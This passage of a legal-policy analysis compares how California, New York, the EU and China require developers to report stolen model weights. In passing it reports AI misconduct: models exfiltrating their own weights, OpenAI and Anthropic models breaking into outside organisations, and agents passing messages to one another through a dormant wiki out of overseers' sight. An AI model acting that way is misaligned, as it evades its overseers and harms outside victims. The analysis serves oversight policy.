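The best argument for the harm condition is probably political. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the September amendments followed talks with his staff. A law that requires late reports of theft may be better than a second veto, particularly as SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and makes developers publish their safety plans. Wiener repeatedly called the bill "light touch". But the record does not establish that Newsom would have vetoed the bill over this one provision. Even after the amendment, the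 industry coalition opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

### The case against it

The main objection is that the report comes too late to contain the theft, because the thief may have passed the file on by the time of the first injury. Waiting for a death or injury also fits badly with the Act's findings, which call for timely reports of "emerging risks".

Several people came close to this objection but did not apply it to stolen weights. In July, the committee quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on the value of government monitoring in other fields, which finds "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards" as well as actual damage. The Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, joined other groups in praising the July list of incidents as "tightly defined", so they evidently did not think that a duty to report every theft made the list too loose.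 By September these sponsors supported the amended bill, and nobody at the hearing spoke against the harm condition.

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* offers a possible reply, which is that governments need to hear about incidents, "such as harms resulting from unauthorized access to model weights", in order to intervene before a catastrophe. On this view, the first injury serves as a warning, because a criminal who uses a stolen model to disrupt one clinic might go on to attack a power grid. A report made after the clinic was disrupted would still be early enough to help prevent the second attack.

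This could work if the thieves cause a smaller injury before a catastrophe. It fails if the first harm is the catastrophe, as it might be if somebody used the model to make a biological weapon. It also depends on the developer connecting the smaller injury to its stolen model, which is unlikely. The developer has at least some chance, however, of detecting a theft on its own systems.

On balance, the arguments for the condition support a narrower duty than the one in the July draft, but they don't support waiting for an injury before requiring a report. SB 1047 had already set a middle course, with a test that excluded access out of harmless curiosity but covered a serious theft from the day the developer discovered it.

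### New York adopted the middle course, then California's rule

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) before SB 53's July hearing. That first version treated stolen weights almost exactly as SB 1047 had. Its list of safety incidents included the theft, accidental release and escape of weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. According to the committee's September analysis, breaches of the Act's transparency requirements carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

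Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement that a theft of weights result in death or bodily injury, but keeps the 72-hour deadline.

The running example illustrates how much each choice matters. The alarm sounds on 10 March, investigators confirm the theft on 30 March, and the developer learns on 20 November that its stolen model led to a patient's death. Where the table gives two dates, the first applies if the alarm was enough to start the reporting period, and the second applies if only confirmation could start it.

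| Text | When theft is reportable | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | It demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 13 March or 2 April |
| RAISE Act as first passed | It gives demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 13 March or 2 April |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Always | 15 days | 25 March or 14 April |
| RAISE Act as amended | It results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | 23 November |
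| SB 53 as enacted | It results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | 5 December |

New York's shorter deadline brings the report forward by 12 days, but the harm condition delays it by more than seven months. A state that wanted to learn of stolen weights earlier would gain far more warning time by changing the harm condition than by shortening the deadline.

### Substituting a federal rule

SB 53, in the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, lets Cal OES adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting. The federal document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

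A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting rules by following the federal ones, and violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal ones. This could make federal guidance, which is normally voluntary, binding on any company that opts in.

For stolen weights, the clause could lead to an earlier report or make no difference. A federal rule that required developers to report every theft within three days would be stricter than California's and could qualify. So could a federal rule that copied California's requirement of death or bodily injury. A federal rule that required reports of all thefts but none about models that deceive their developers would be harder to judge, because it would be stricter than SB 53 in one respect and weaker in another. Cal OES would have to decide whether it was equivalent overall.

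The federal rule also need not require a report to California. If a developer opted into a federal rule that required reports only to a federal agency, that agency might learn of a theft within days, while Cal OES would not learn of it unless the agency told it. That may be acceptable if the federal agency is better able to find the thief.

The clause covers only federal documents, so Cal OES could not use it to accept reports made under the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, whatever those measures require. Cal OES also could not designate the Frontier Act, a federal bill from July 2026, unless Congress passed it.

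### Federal preemption

California controls substitution, because Cal OES decides which federal rules are good enough, but it does not control preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could forbid states to regulate the reporting of AI incidents even if it replaced their rules with weaker ones or none at all. The July draft of SB 53 stated that it would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but this clause only restated the existing principle.

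In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to prepare legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so developers must keep complying unless Congress acts or a court blocks the law. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Newsom's administration proposed to strengthen it.

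Wiener and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said in 2025 that they would prefer federal rules. The value of such rules for stolen weights would depend on which version of California's text Congress followed. A national law based on the July draft would give the federal government notice of a theft within about two weeks of its discovery. One based on the enacted Act would apply California's harm condition nationwide, and if it also preempted state law, no state could require an earlier report.

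## The European Union: a five-day report for exfiltrated weights, and doubts about its legal basis

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to report the exfiltration of model weights. As worded, the deadline applies even if no one has been hurt. If it is enforceable, a European authority would learn of many thefts months before California's authorities do. But the Code is voluntary, and the AI Act, the binding law behind it, requires reports only of "serious incidents", which it defines by a list of harms that does not mention theft.

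### The binding rule

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline in days. Providers must report relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

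According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

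Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The theft of an older model may therefore not be reportable under the Act yet, even if the model is still widely used.

### Four deadlines

In Measure 9.3 of its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets four deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Which deadline applies depends on what the involvement of the developer's model led to.

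| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to | Is this harm listed in the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | No |
| 10 days | A person's death | Yes |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes |

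Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The developer need not be certain, because it must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. In the running example, the alarm sounds on 10 March and investigators confirm the theft on 30 March. The report is due on 15 March if the alarm gave the developer good reason to suspect exfiltration, and on 4 April if only the investigation did. Measure 9.3 allows delay in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

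The initial report covers seven points:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the resulting harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's involvement;
- the developer's response;
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do.

This is much more than the four items California requires. The last point could be particularly useful after a theft, since the developer could ask the authorities to warn likely targets. A developer that lacks some of the information must say so in the report, so it must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

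Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the authorities at least every four weeks. If the initial report were filed on 15 March, the next two updates would be due by 12 April and 10 May. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns that the developer found while monitoring the model.

It is not obvious when a theft counts as resolved, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The Code's definition requires corrective measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the systemic risk. A developer could probably treat the theft as resolved while the thief still had the weights, provided it had repaired its defences and done what it could to assess and mitigate the risk from the stolen copy.

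### Access, associated assets and trivial cases

The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, a model's weights "or associated assets" from their secure storage, by any "unauthorised actor" or by the model itself. The definition covers an intruder who reaches the weights without copying them, and it may also cover one who takes only other files. The Code does not define associated assets, but they could plausibly include the code that describes the model's architecture, which a thief needs to run the weights.

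The Code defines "including" as introducing examples that a term must cover at a minimum. Exfiltration is one of the examples given for a "serious cybersecurity breach", so it always counts as one, and a developer cannot avoid the five-day report by arguing that a particular case was minor.

Taken literally, the Code would require a five-day report if an engineer opened the weights file a day after their permission expired. California's industry coalition objected to vague reporting triggers in general, and this would be a fair example. However, the Code lets the level of detail match the severity of the incident, so a harmless lapse might need only a short notice.

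The reference to "secure storage" could exclude some cases. If an employee moves the weights to an unprotected server and a stranger downloads them, the download doesn't take them out of secure storage. The employee's move did, but the employee may have had permission to make it. The chapter elsewhere treats accidental leakage as an insider threat, so the AI Office would have good reason to expect a report anyway.

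### Who has signed, and what a late report could cost

OpenAI has signed the full Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to stolen weights, and Meta declined to sign.

A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 55. According to the Commission's FAQ, the company must show that it complies through "alternative adequate means" and argue why they are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. The Commission could treat five days as the limit for undue delay for all companies, but one that hasn't signed could reply that it never agreed to that deadline. The Code also allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments, although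 few companies of that size train models this large.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas California can fine it at most $1 million per violation. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission can also cut off a company's access to the EU market. Either sanction is far more likely than California's penalty to persuade a company to report a theft it could otherwise keep secret.

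These fines are for breaches of the Act, however, and missing a deadline in the Code is not necessarily one. The Code describes itself as a guide to demonstrating compliance and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a harmless theft is not a serious incident under the Act, a signatory that reported it after three weeks may not have broken the law, even though it broke its commitment under the Code.

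### The Act lists harms, and theft is not one of them

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes, directly or indirectly, a harm on the Act's list. The list, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, consists of:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
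- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code cannot extend this list. Under its glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing reading of the Code, and the deadlines in Measure 9.3 are part of a commitment to report "serious incidents". A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a theft that has already led to a listed harm, which would make the EU rule work much like California's.

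On that reading, the five-day deadline would only speed up some reports, because the other three deadlines already cover every harm in the Act's list. For example, if a theft had led to a death, the developer would have five days to report it instead of ten. It seems more likely that the drafters wanted exfiltration reported whether or not anyone had been hurt. But their intention cannot override the Act's wording if the two conflict.

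A better answer is that theft of the weights can itself be "serious harm to property". The phrase does not exclude the developer's own property, and there is no minimum loss like California's $1 billion. A European regulator could reasonably call the loss of a model serious even if the model cost a fraction of that sum to train. On this reading, the harm occurs when the thief copies the weights, even if nobody else has been harmed.

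The developer could reply that it still has its own copy, so nothing has been damaged. It could add that listing "property" beside the environment suggests the word means physical things. DLA Piper notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticised. The argument that property was harmed is also weaker if an intruder viewed the file without copying it, since that may have caused the developer no loss.

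If the thief also took personal data, such as users' conversations, the developer might have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. That would be another way for the incident to fall within the Act's list, but it would not apply if the thief took only the weights.

The Commission seems to favour a broad reading. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidance does not bind companies. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that did not report a theft would therefore risk an investigation, but it would have a respectable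 defence in court.

The purpose of reporting also favours the Commission, though it does not show that the Act covers events that have harmed nobody. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system". The draft concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which fall under a different article but are subject to the same definition of a serious incident. An early warning can still depend on harm, because the first injury from a faulty product may warn a regulator about thousands of others.

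Another objection is that Article 3(49) refers to an "AI system", meaning roughly a product built around a model, whereas weights in storage are part of a model. But Article 55 imposes the reporting duty on providers of models, so a strict distinction between models and systems would leave some of those providers with nothing to report.

### Whether the model was "involved" in its own theft

Measure 9.3 applies if "the involvement of their model" directly or indirectly led to the breach. This fits self-exfiltration well, because the model's actions cause the copy to leave. Theft by a person, such as an employee copying the file to a USB drive, fits badly because the model is only the thing stolen.

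Other parts of the Code also read as if the drafters had a misbehaving model in mind. For example, the root cause analysis in the final report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. If an employee copies the weights from a disk, no model output led to the incident, so the developer would have to leave that part blank.

The best reply is that the definition of exfiltration includes access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor" as well as by the model. The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" likewise extend the term beyond self-exfiltration. The drafters evidently wanted thefts by people to be reportable, and the natural way to achieve that is to treat the model as involved when its weights are stolen.

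A developer determined not to report could still read those words more narrowly, as covering only cases that involve both an unauthorised person and the model, such as when an outsider tricks a model with access to the company's servers into sending out its own weights. The reference to unauthorised actors would then have some effect even if ordinary theft fell outside the measure. This reading seems rather strained, because the Code asks signatories to interpret it in the light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a criminal's copy poses much the same risk however the criminal obtained it.

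The wording matters more when one company's model steals another company's weights. The company whose model stole the weights clearly must report, because its model's involvement led to a breach. The company that lost the weights knows more about what was stolen, but whether it must report depends on the disputed meaning of "involvement".

Harm that follows a theft is easier to classify. The Code defines "use" of a model to include use by people other than the developer, and makes no exception for people who stole it. If police tell the developer on 20 November that its stolen model was used in the attack on the hospital and that the attack led to a patient's death, the developer must report the death by 30 November. That is five days before California's deadline and, on the broad reading of the Code, more than eight months after the developer should have reported the theft.

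### Where the Act's preamble mentions theft

Recital 115 deals with incidents and theft in different sentences. The text on the European Commission's website first says that providers should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The next sentence begins with "Furthermore" and is about cybersecurity. Model theft appears only after that, in a list of things that cybersecurity protection should take into account.

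One could infer that legislators wanted theft to be prevented but did not intend to require that it be reported. They had clearly thought about stolen models, yet did not add theft to the list in Article 3(49). The word "causes" also supports this reading, because developing or using a model does not normally cause somebody to steal it.

But an event can be both a security failure and an incident. The cybersecurity passage also lists circumvention of safety measures. If somebody circumvented a model's safeguards and used the model to kill someone, the death would still be reportable. The passage describes what a provider must guard against but does not specify which failures it must report.

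Recitals explain the articles of an EU law and do not create duties, so the placement of one phrase cannot decide the question. This doubt is weaker than the one about the list of harms and largely depends on it. Whether theft is a serious incident depends on whether it counts as serious harm to property, and the recital cannot change that.

### Models that have not been released

Under the Code, developers report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, before a model goes on the market. Many lawyers doubt that the Act applies that early. This matters because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

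Two provisions support the narrower reading. Article 3(63), which the Commission's guidelines quote, defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities before that point. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that it was unclear what happens when a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

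The question arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting regime because of Article 2(8). The Next Web likewise states that Article 55's duties begin only when a model goes on the market.

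Other parts of the Act suggest that the reporting duty begins before release. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development" of a model, which would be an odd choice of word if the duty began only at release. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The Act therefore regulates at least some models before release, although a duty to notify the Commission about a model does not imply a duty to report its theft.

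According to the Commission's FAQ, "placing on the market" also includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run part of its public service might therefore have already placed it on the market. The Code treats different versions of a model as one model for most purposes, so the theft of an unprotected internal version of a released model should be reportable.

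None of this helps much with a new model that its developer has trained but so far used only for research. The exclusion in Article 3(63) describes such a model almost exactly, and the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. SB 53 does cover unreleased models, but it requires a report only after death or injury.

A signatory whose model weights are stolen before launch may still have to disclose the theft by the time it launches the model. By the time it places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's security and justifies its risks as acceptable. A report that left out the theft of the weights a month earlier would be seriously misleading. If the company abandoned the launch because of the theft, it might never have to tell the AI Office.

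### A harmless theft as a near miss

If a theft that has hurt nobody is not a serious incident, it may still be what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but "ultimately did not". This is the most natural label for a theft that has not yet caused harm, though it is slightly awkward for stolen weights, because the copy remains dangerous and nobody yet knows whether a serious incident will follow.

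The Code sets no deadline specifically for reporting near misses. But signatories must update a model's Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses among its examples of such grounds. A theft of the weights would often provide them too, because a developer that justified the risks by citing its filters, account checks and monitoring can no longer rely on those safeguards for the stolen copy.

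The theft would also require the developer to reassess the model's systemic risks. The developer must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and provide it to the AI Office within five business days of final approval. If the developer confirms the theft on 30 March and approves the update on 11 May, the AI Office would learn of the theft by about 18 May. That is roughly two months after the five-day report would have been due, but six months before police connect the theft to the patient's death.

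This route avoids most of the difficulties with Measure 9.3. It does not depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, and it applies even if the model did nothing to cause the theft. But it is slower, and the word "reasonable" leaves the developer room to delay. It also binds only signatories.

A developer could also argue that the theft did not undermine its justification, perhaps because the stolen model was no more dangerous than ones already available for free. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment altogether if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download.

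### How the security duty could expose a theft

Article 55(1)(d) separately requires providers to protect a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's FAQ lists theft among the threats this protection should prevent. This duty does not require providers to report a breach, but it gives the AI Office a reason to ask questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, including how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Office asked whether anyone had gained unauthorised access to the weights, a provider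 would have to disclose a theft even if it had no duty to report it unprompted.

This depends on the AI Office asking specifically about breaches, and asking after one has happened. A request sent in August cannot reveal a theft in October, and a provider could truthfully answer a general question about security practices without mentioning past breaches. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, but testing a model reveals little about whether someone else has a copy.

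Signatories must also submit any available reports from independent security reviewers with the Model Report. Employees can alert the authorities through the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool. Either route could expose a theft that a company had decided not to report, but neither has a deadline.

The security duty also gives developers a reason not to report thefts. A successful theft suggests that the protection may have been inadequate, so a company that reports one may risk a fine under Article 55(1)(d). The Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal says the Commission takes the same view. This assurance is limited, since the AI Office could still investigate what the report described.

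However, a theft does not always prove that the developer breached its obligations. The Code asks signatories to defend their models at least against insiders and against outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Signatories must also plan for other attackers they expect. A foreign intelligence service might still get past defences that met this standard, and the developer would then have less to fear from reporting the theft.

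### Reporting in practice

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers submit reports through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Non-signatories also use the platform to explain how they intend to comply with the Act.

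The Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that American authorities could benefit from this. A European report might then alert the United States to the theft of an American company's weights before California had a right to be told.

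OpenAI has reported at least two incidents to the AI Office, neither involving stolen weights. One was the attack on Hugging Face. Commission officials said at the end of July 2026 that OpenAI had told them about that attack before it became public, and that Anthropic had done the same after its models broke into three organisations (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

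In the other case, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another for two months through a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later confirmed that the company had filed an incident report but would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard.

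The legal basis of these reports is also unclear. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the wiki report was meant to meet, and that the episode involved no theft or demonstrated harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI may have reported because it believed the Act required it, because it had signed the Code, or because it expected the attack to become public anyway. A company might not report a theft that only it and the thief knew about.

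OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The resulting investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An answer would also help to establish whether the Act covers stolen unreleased models.

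Experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October Lawfare article, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to say that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, since it caused no death, injury or other listed harm.

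A quiet theft of weights would be a harder case in one respect, because the stolen copy might sit unused for months, whereas OpenAI's models had to some degree damaged or disrupted the systems of an outside victim, Hugging Face. But if the thief took a model that was already on the European market, the exemption for research and testing would be much less of an obstacle.

Some proposed reforms would remove the doubt. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena, who write mainly about American state laws, argue that model theft should be reportable even if it has harmed nobody. In the EU, rewriting the Code would not settle the question, because the Act's definition would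 still prevail. Legislators would have to add theft to Article 3(49), or the Court of Justice would have to rule that the existing list already covers it.

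## China: grading stolen weights as a cybersecurity or data incident

China's main rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents do not mention model weights. A developer whose weights are stolen has to fit the theft into categories written for other events, such as hacked news sites, leaked personal records and power cuts. If the theft is serious enough, the developer has at most four hours to report it, even if nobody has been hurt. The EU's Code allows five days and California's Act allows 15. The threshold for seriousness is much harder to work out than the deadline.

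### Who has to report

The Reporting Measures apply to "network operators" that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, defines an operator as a network's owner or manager, or a provider of network services. These operators include foreign companies that operate networks or offer online services in China, according to *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

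The Measures set no threshold of computing power or revenue, so a start-up with a small model has the same duty as a large company, and the same test applies to the theft of a half-trained checkpoint as to that of a finished model. An American developer that serves nobody in China and has no computers there would presumably fall outside the Measures. It is less clear whether they cover a foreign company that serves Chinese customers but loses its weights from a server in another country. The company is a network operator in China, but the theft happened elsewhere, and the Measures do not specify which fact determines whether they apply.

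A cloud company that stores another firm's weights also owns a network, so under the definition it probably has its own duty to report a break-in. Article 5 also requires operators to use contracts to make their security and maintenance suppliers tell them promptly about any incident and help report it. This makes a developer less likely to miss a theft that another company noticed first.

The Measures mostly set out when and how to report incidents. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the duties themselves come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Measures add no new substantive ones. The source of the duties matters for the penalties, and for thefts that the Measures do not require anyone to report.

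### What counts as an incident

Article 12 defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data or applications in it, and adversely affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a fault in software or hardware, or a natural disaster. These causes cover theft by outsiders or insiders and accidental leaks. They should also cover self-exfiltration, because a model that sends out its own weights is at least arguably faulty software. A break-in that the defences stop in time has probably harmed nothing, so it is not an incident.

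The official grading guide attached to the Measures lists stolen data alongside lost, altered or forged data. This makes it difficult for a developer to argue, as it could in the EU, that copying a file does not harm the file.

The required effect on the state, society or the economy is more open to dispute. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* interprets it as limiting the Measures to incidents that damage China's public interest. A developer could therefore argue that the loss of its trade secrets harmed only itself. However, the grading guide counts direct economic loss without requiring that the public bear it, and treats a sufficiently serious *threat* to security or the economy as enough. A theft that meets the guide's test for a high grade would presumably also count as an incident, so the developer's argument looks weak, though the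 definition comes first and the guide only applies it.

### The four grades

The grading guide divides incidents into four grades: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. An operator that learns of an incident first grades it, and must report it if it is relatively major or worse. Many of the guide's tests concern outages of websites and essential services. These are of little use here because a thief who copies weights usually has no reason to interrupt a service. The tests most relevant to theft are listed below, in Morgan Lewis's translation of the final guide of September 2025.

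| Grade | Data leaked or stolen | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Core or important data, posing a particularly serious threat | 100 million | 100 million yuan |
| Major | Core or important data, posing a serious threat | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | Important data, posing a relatively serious threat | 1 million | 5 million yuan |
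| General | Lesser incidents | Fewer than 1 million | Less than 5 million yuan |

The threat in the second column is to "national security and social stability". Meeting any one test is enough, according to Latham & Watkins, and a figure equal to the threshold counts. Five million yuan is roughly $700,000. The guide introduces the specific tests with the word "generally", so a regulator could probably depart from them in an unusual case.

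Each of the three reportable grades also has a general clause. The clause for relatively major incidents covers any other incident that poses a relatively serious threat to, or has a relatively serious impact on, national security, social order, economic development or the public interest.

None of these tests requires death or injury. The economic test requires a loss, but the theft itself can cause one, and a threat alone can meet the other relevant tests. A Chinese authority could therefore learn of a theft before the thief uses the stolen weights.

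### One, two or four hours

How long an operator has depends on what kind of organisation it is.

| Operator | Time to report | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The government department that protects that infrastructure, and the police |
| Central government body or a unit directly under it | 2 hours | Its own cyberspace office |
| Any other operator | 4 hours | The provincial branch of the CAC |

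These are maximum times, and operators are supposed to report sooner if they can. Latham & Watkins explain that a company belongs in the first group only if the authorities have notified it that it runs critical infrastructure, so a developer would know if it were in that group. Most commercial AI developers probably have four hours to report, while a state research institute that trained its own model might have two.

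The provincial CAC has one hour to pass a report of a major or particularly major incident to the national CAC. If such an incident involves critical infrastructure, the protecting department has half an hour to pass the report to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. If a developer grades a theft as only relatively major, the report may stay with the provincial office, at least at first.

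The Measures do not state exactly when the four-hour period begins. Latham & Watkins think it probably runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, which fits earlier CAC guidance. In the running example, suppose the alarm sounds at 9 a.m. on 10 March. If the alarm makes the developer aware, its report is due by 1 p.m. that day. If the developer becomes aware only when the completed investigation confirms the incident on 30 March, the report is due four hours after that confirmation.

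Four hours is little time to investigate a possible theft, so the Measures let an operator begin with a partial report. The first report must identify the organisation and the affected systems, and give the time, place, type and grade of the incident, its effects so far, and the operator's response. The operator can add causes and likely developments later. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) shows that the CAC's official form allows 72 hours from the first report for these additions. China Law Library's translation of the Measures gives 24 hours, but AnJie Broad's translation says only "in a timely manner". Under the 72-hour limit, the developer in the example would have until 1 p.m. on 13 March.

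The first report, however, must include the incident's grade, so the developer has to judge how serious the theft is when it may know only that a very large file has left its systems.

A full report also covers possible attackers, how they got in, which weaknesses they used, and any help the operator wants from the government. This would be more useful for finding a thief than the four items California requires. The report does not specifically have to describe what a stolen model can do, though a developer could explain this under the heading of possible further harm. If important new facts emerge, the operator must file a supplementary report. Within 30 days of finishing its response, it must send a final report on the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it has fixed.

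### Weights as important or core data

The national standard GB/T 43697, in force since October 2024, defines important data as data in particular fields, groups or regions that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked, altered or destroyed. Its Annex G helps companies identify such data. CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024) explains that the standard is recommended, but that the annex is a normative part of it.

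Annex G lists 17 categories of factors. Of those described in Linklaters' *China* (2024), four could apply to model weights:

- data that relates to China's scientific and technological strength or affects its international competitiveness;
- source code or "important parameters" of items whose export China controls;
- trade secrets of key businesses, where they relate to industrial competitiveness;
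- data that may affect the security of AI.

Weights are literally parameters, but the drafters may well have meant engineering specifications by that word, and the factor applies only if China controls the export of the model or its technology. The factor on scientific strength fits better. If a foreign government or foreign competitor obtained one of China's most capable models, officials could reasonably see this as a loss to the country and not just to the company. The factor on AI security might also apply, because somebody with the weights can look for ways to attack every product that runs on the same model.

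The main argument against treating weights as important data is that the standard generally excludes data that affects only a single organisation or person, as Linklaters notes. The weights of a model that answers questions about train tickets may be worth a lot to their owner, but their theft would hardly endanger the economy. None of the factors in Annex G mentions weights, so applying them to weights is an inference. That inference seems strong for a leading general-purpose model and weak for most others. Regulators can settle the matter for a particular industry or region by publishing a catalogue of important data.

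Even if the weights are important data, the grading guide requires a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability before the theft is reportable on this ground. A developer could argue that the theft threatens neither. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, however, classes any breach of important or core data as relatively major or worse, whatever the volume. This reading makes some sense, because data is only important if its loss could be dangerous. But it makes the guide's threat requirement almost redundant, so a developer that relied on the guide's wording would have a reasonable case.

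Core data is the higher class, covering the data that matters most to the state. The weights of an ordinary commercial model are unlikely to qualify, but those of a model built into national defence or the running of the power grid might. The test for a relatively major incident does not mention core data, so a theft of it would normally be at least major, though the grade under the guide also depends on how serious the threat is. The rules for banks and insurers are simpler, because their grading annex, *数据安全事件分级*, puts any leak or illegal acquisition of core data in the top grade.

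### Weights that are state secrets

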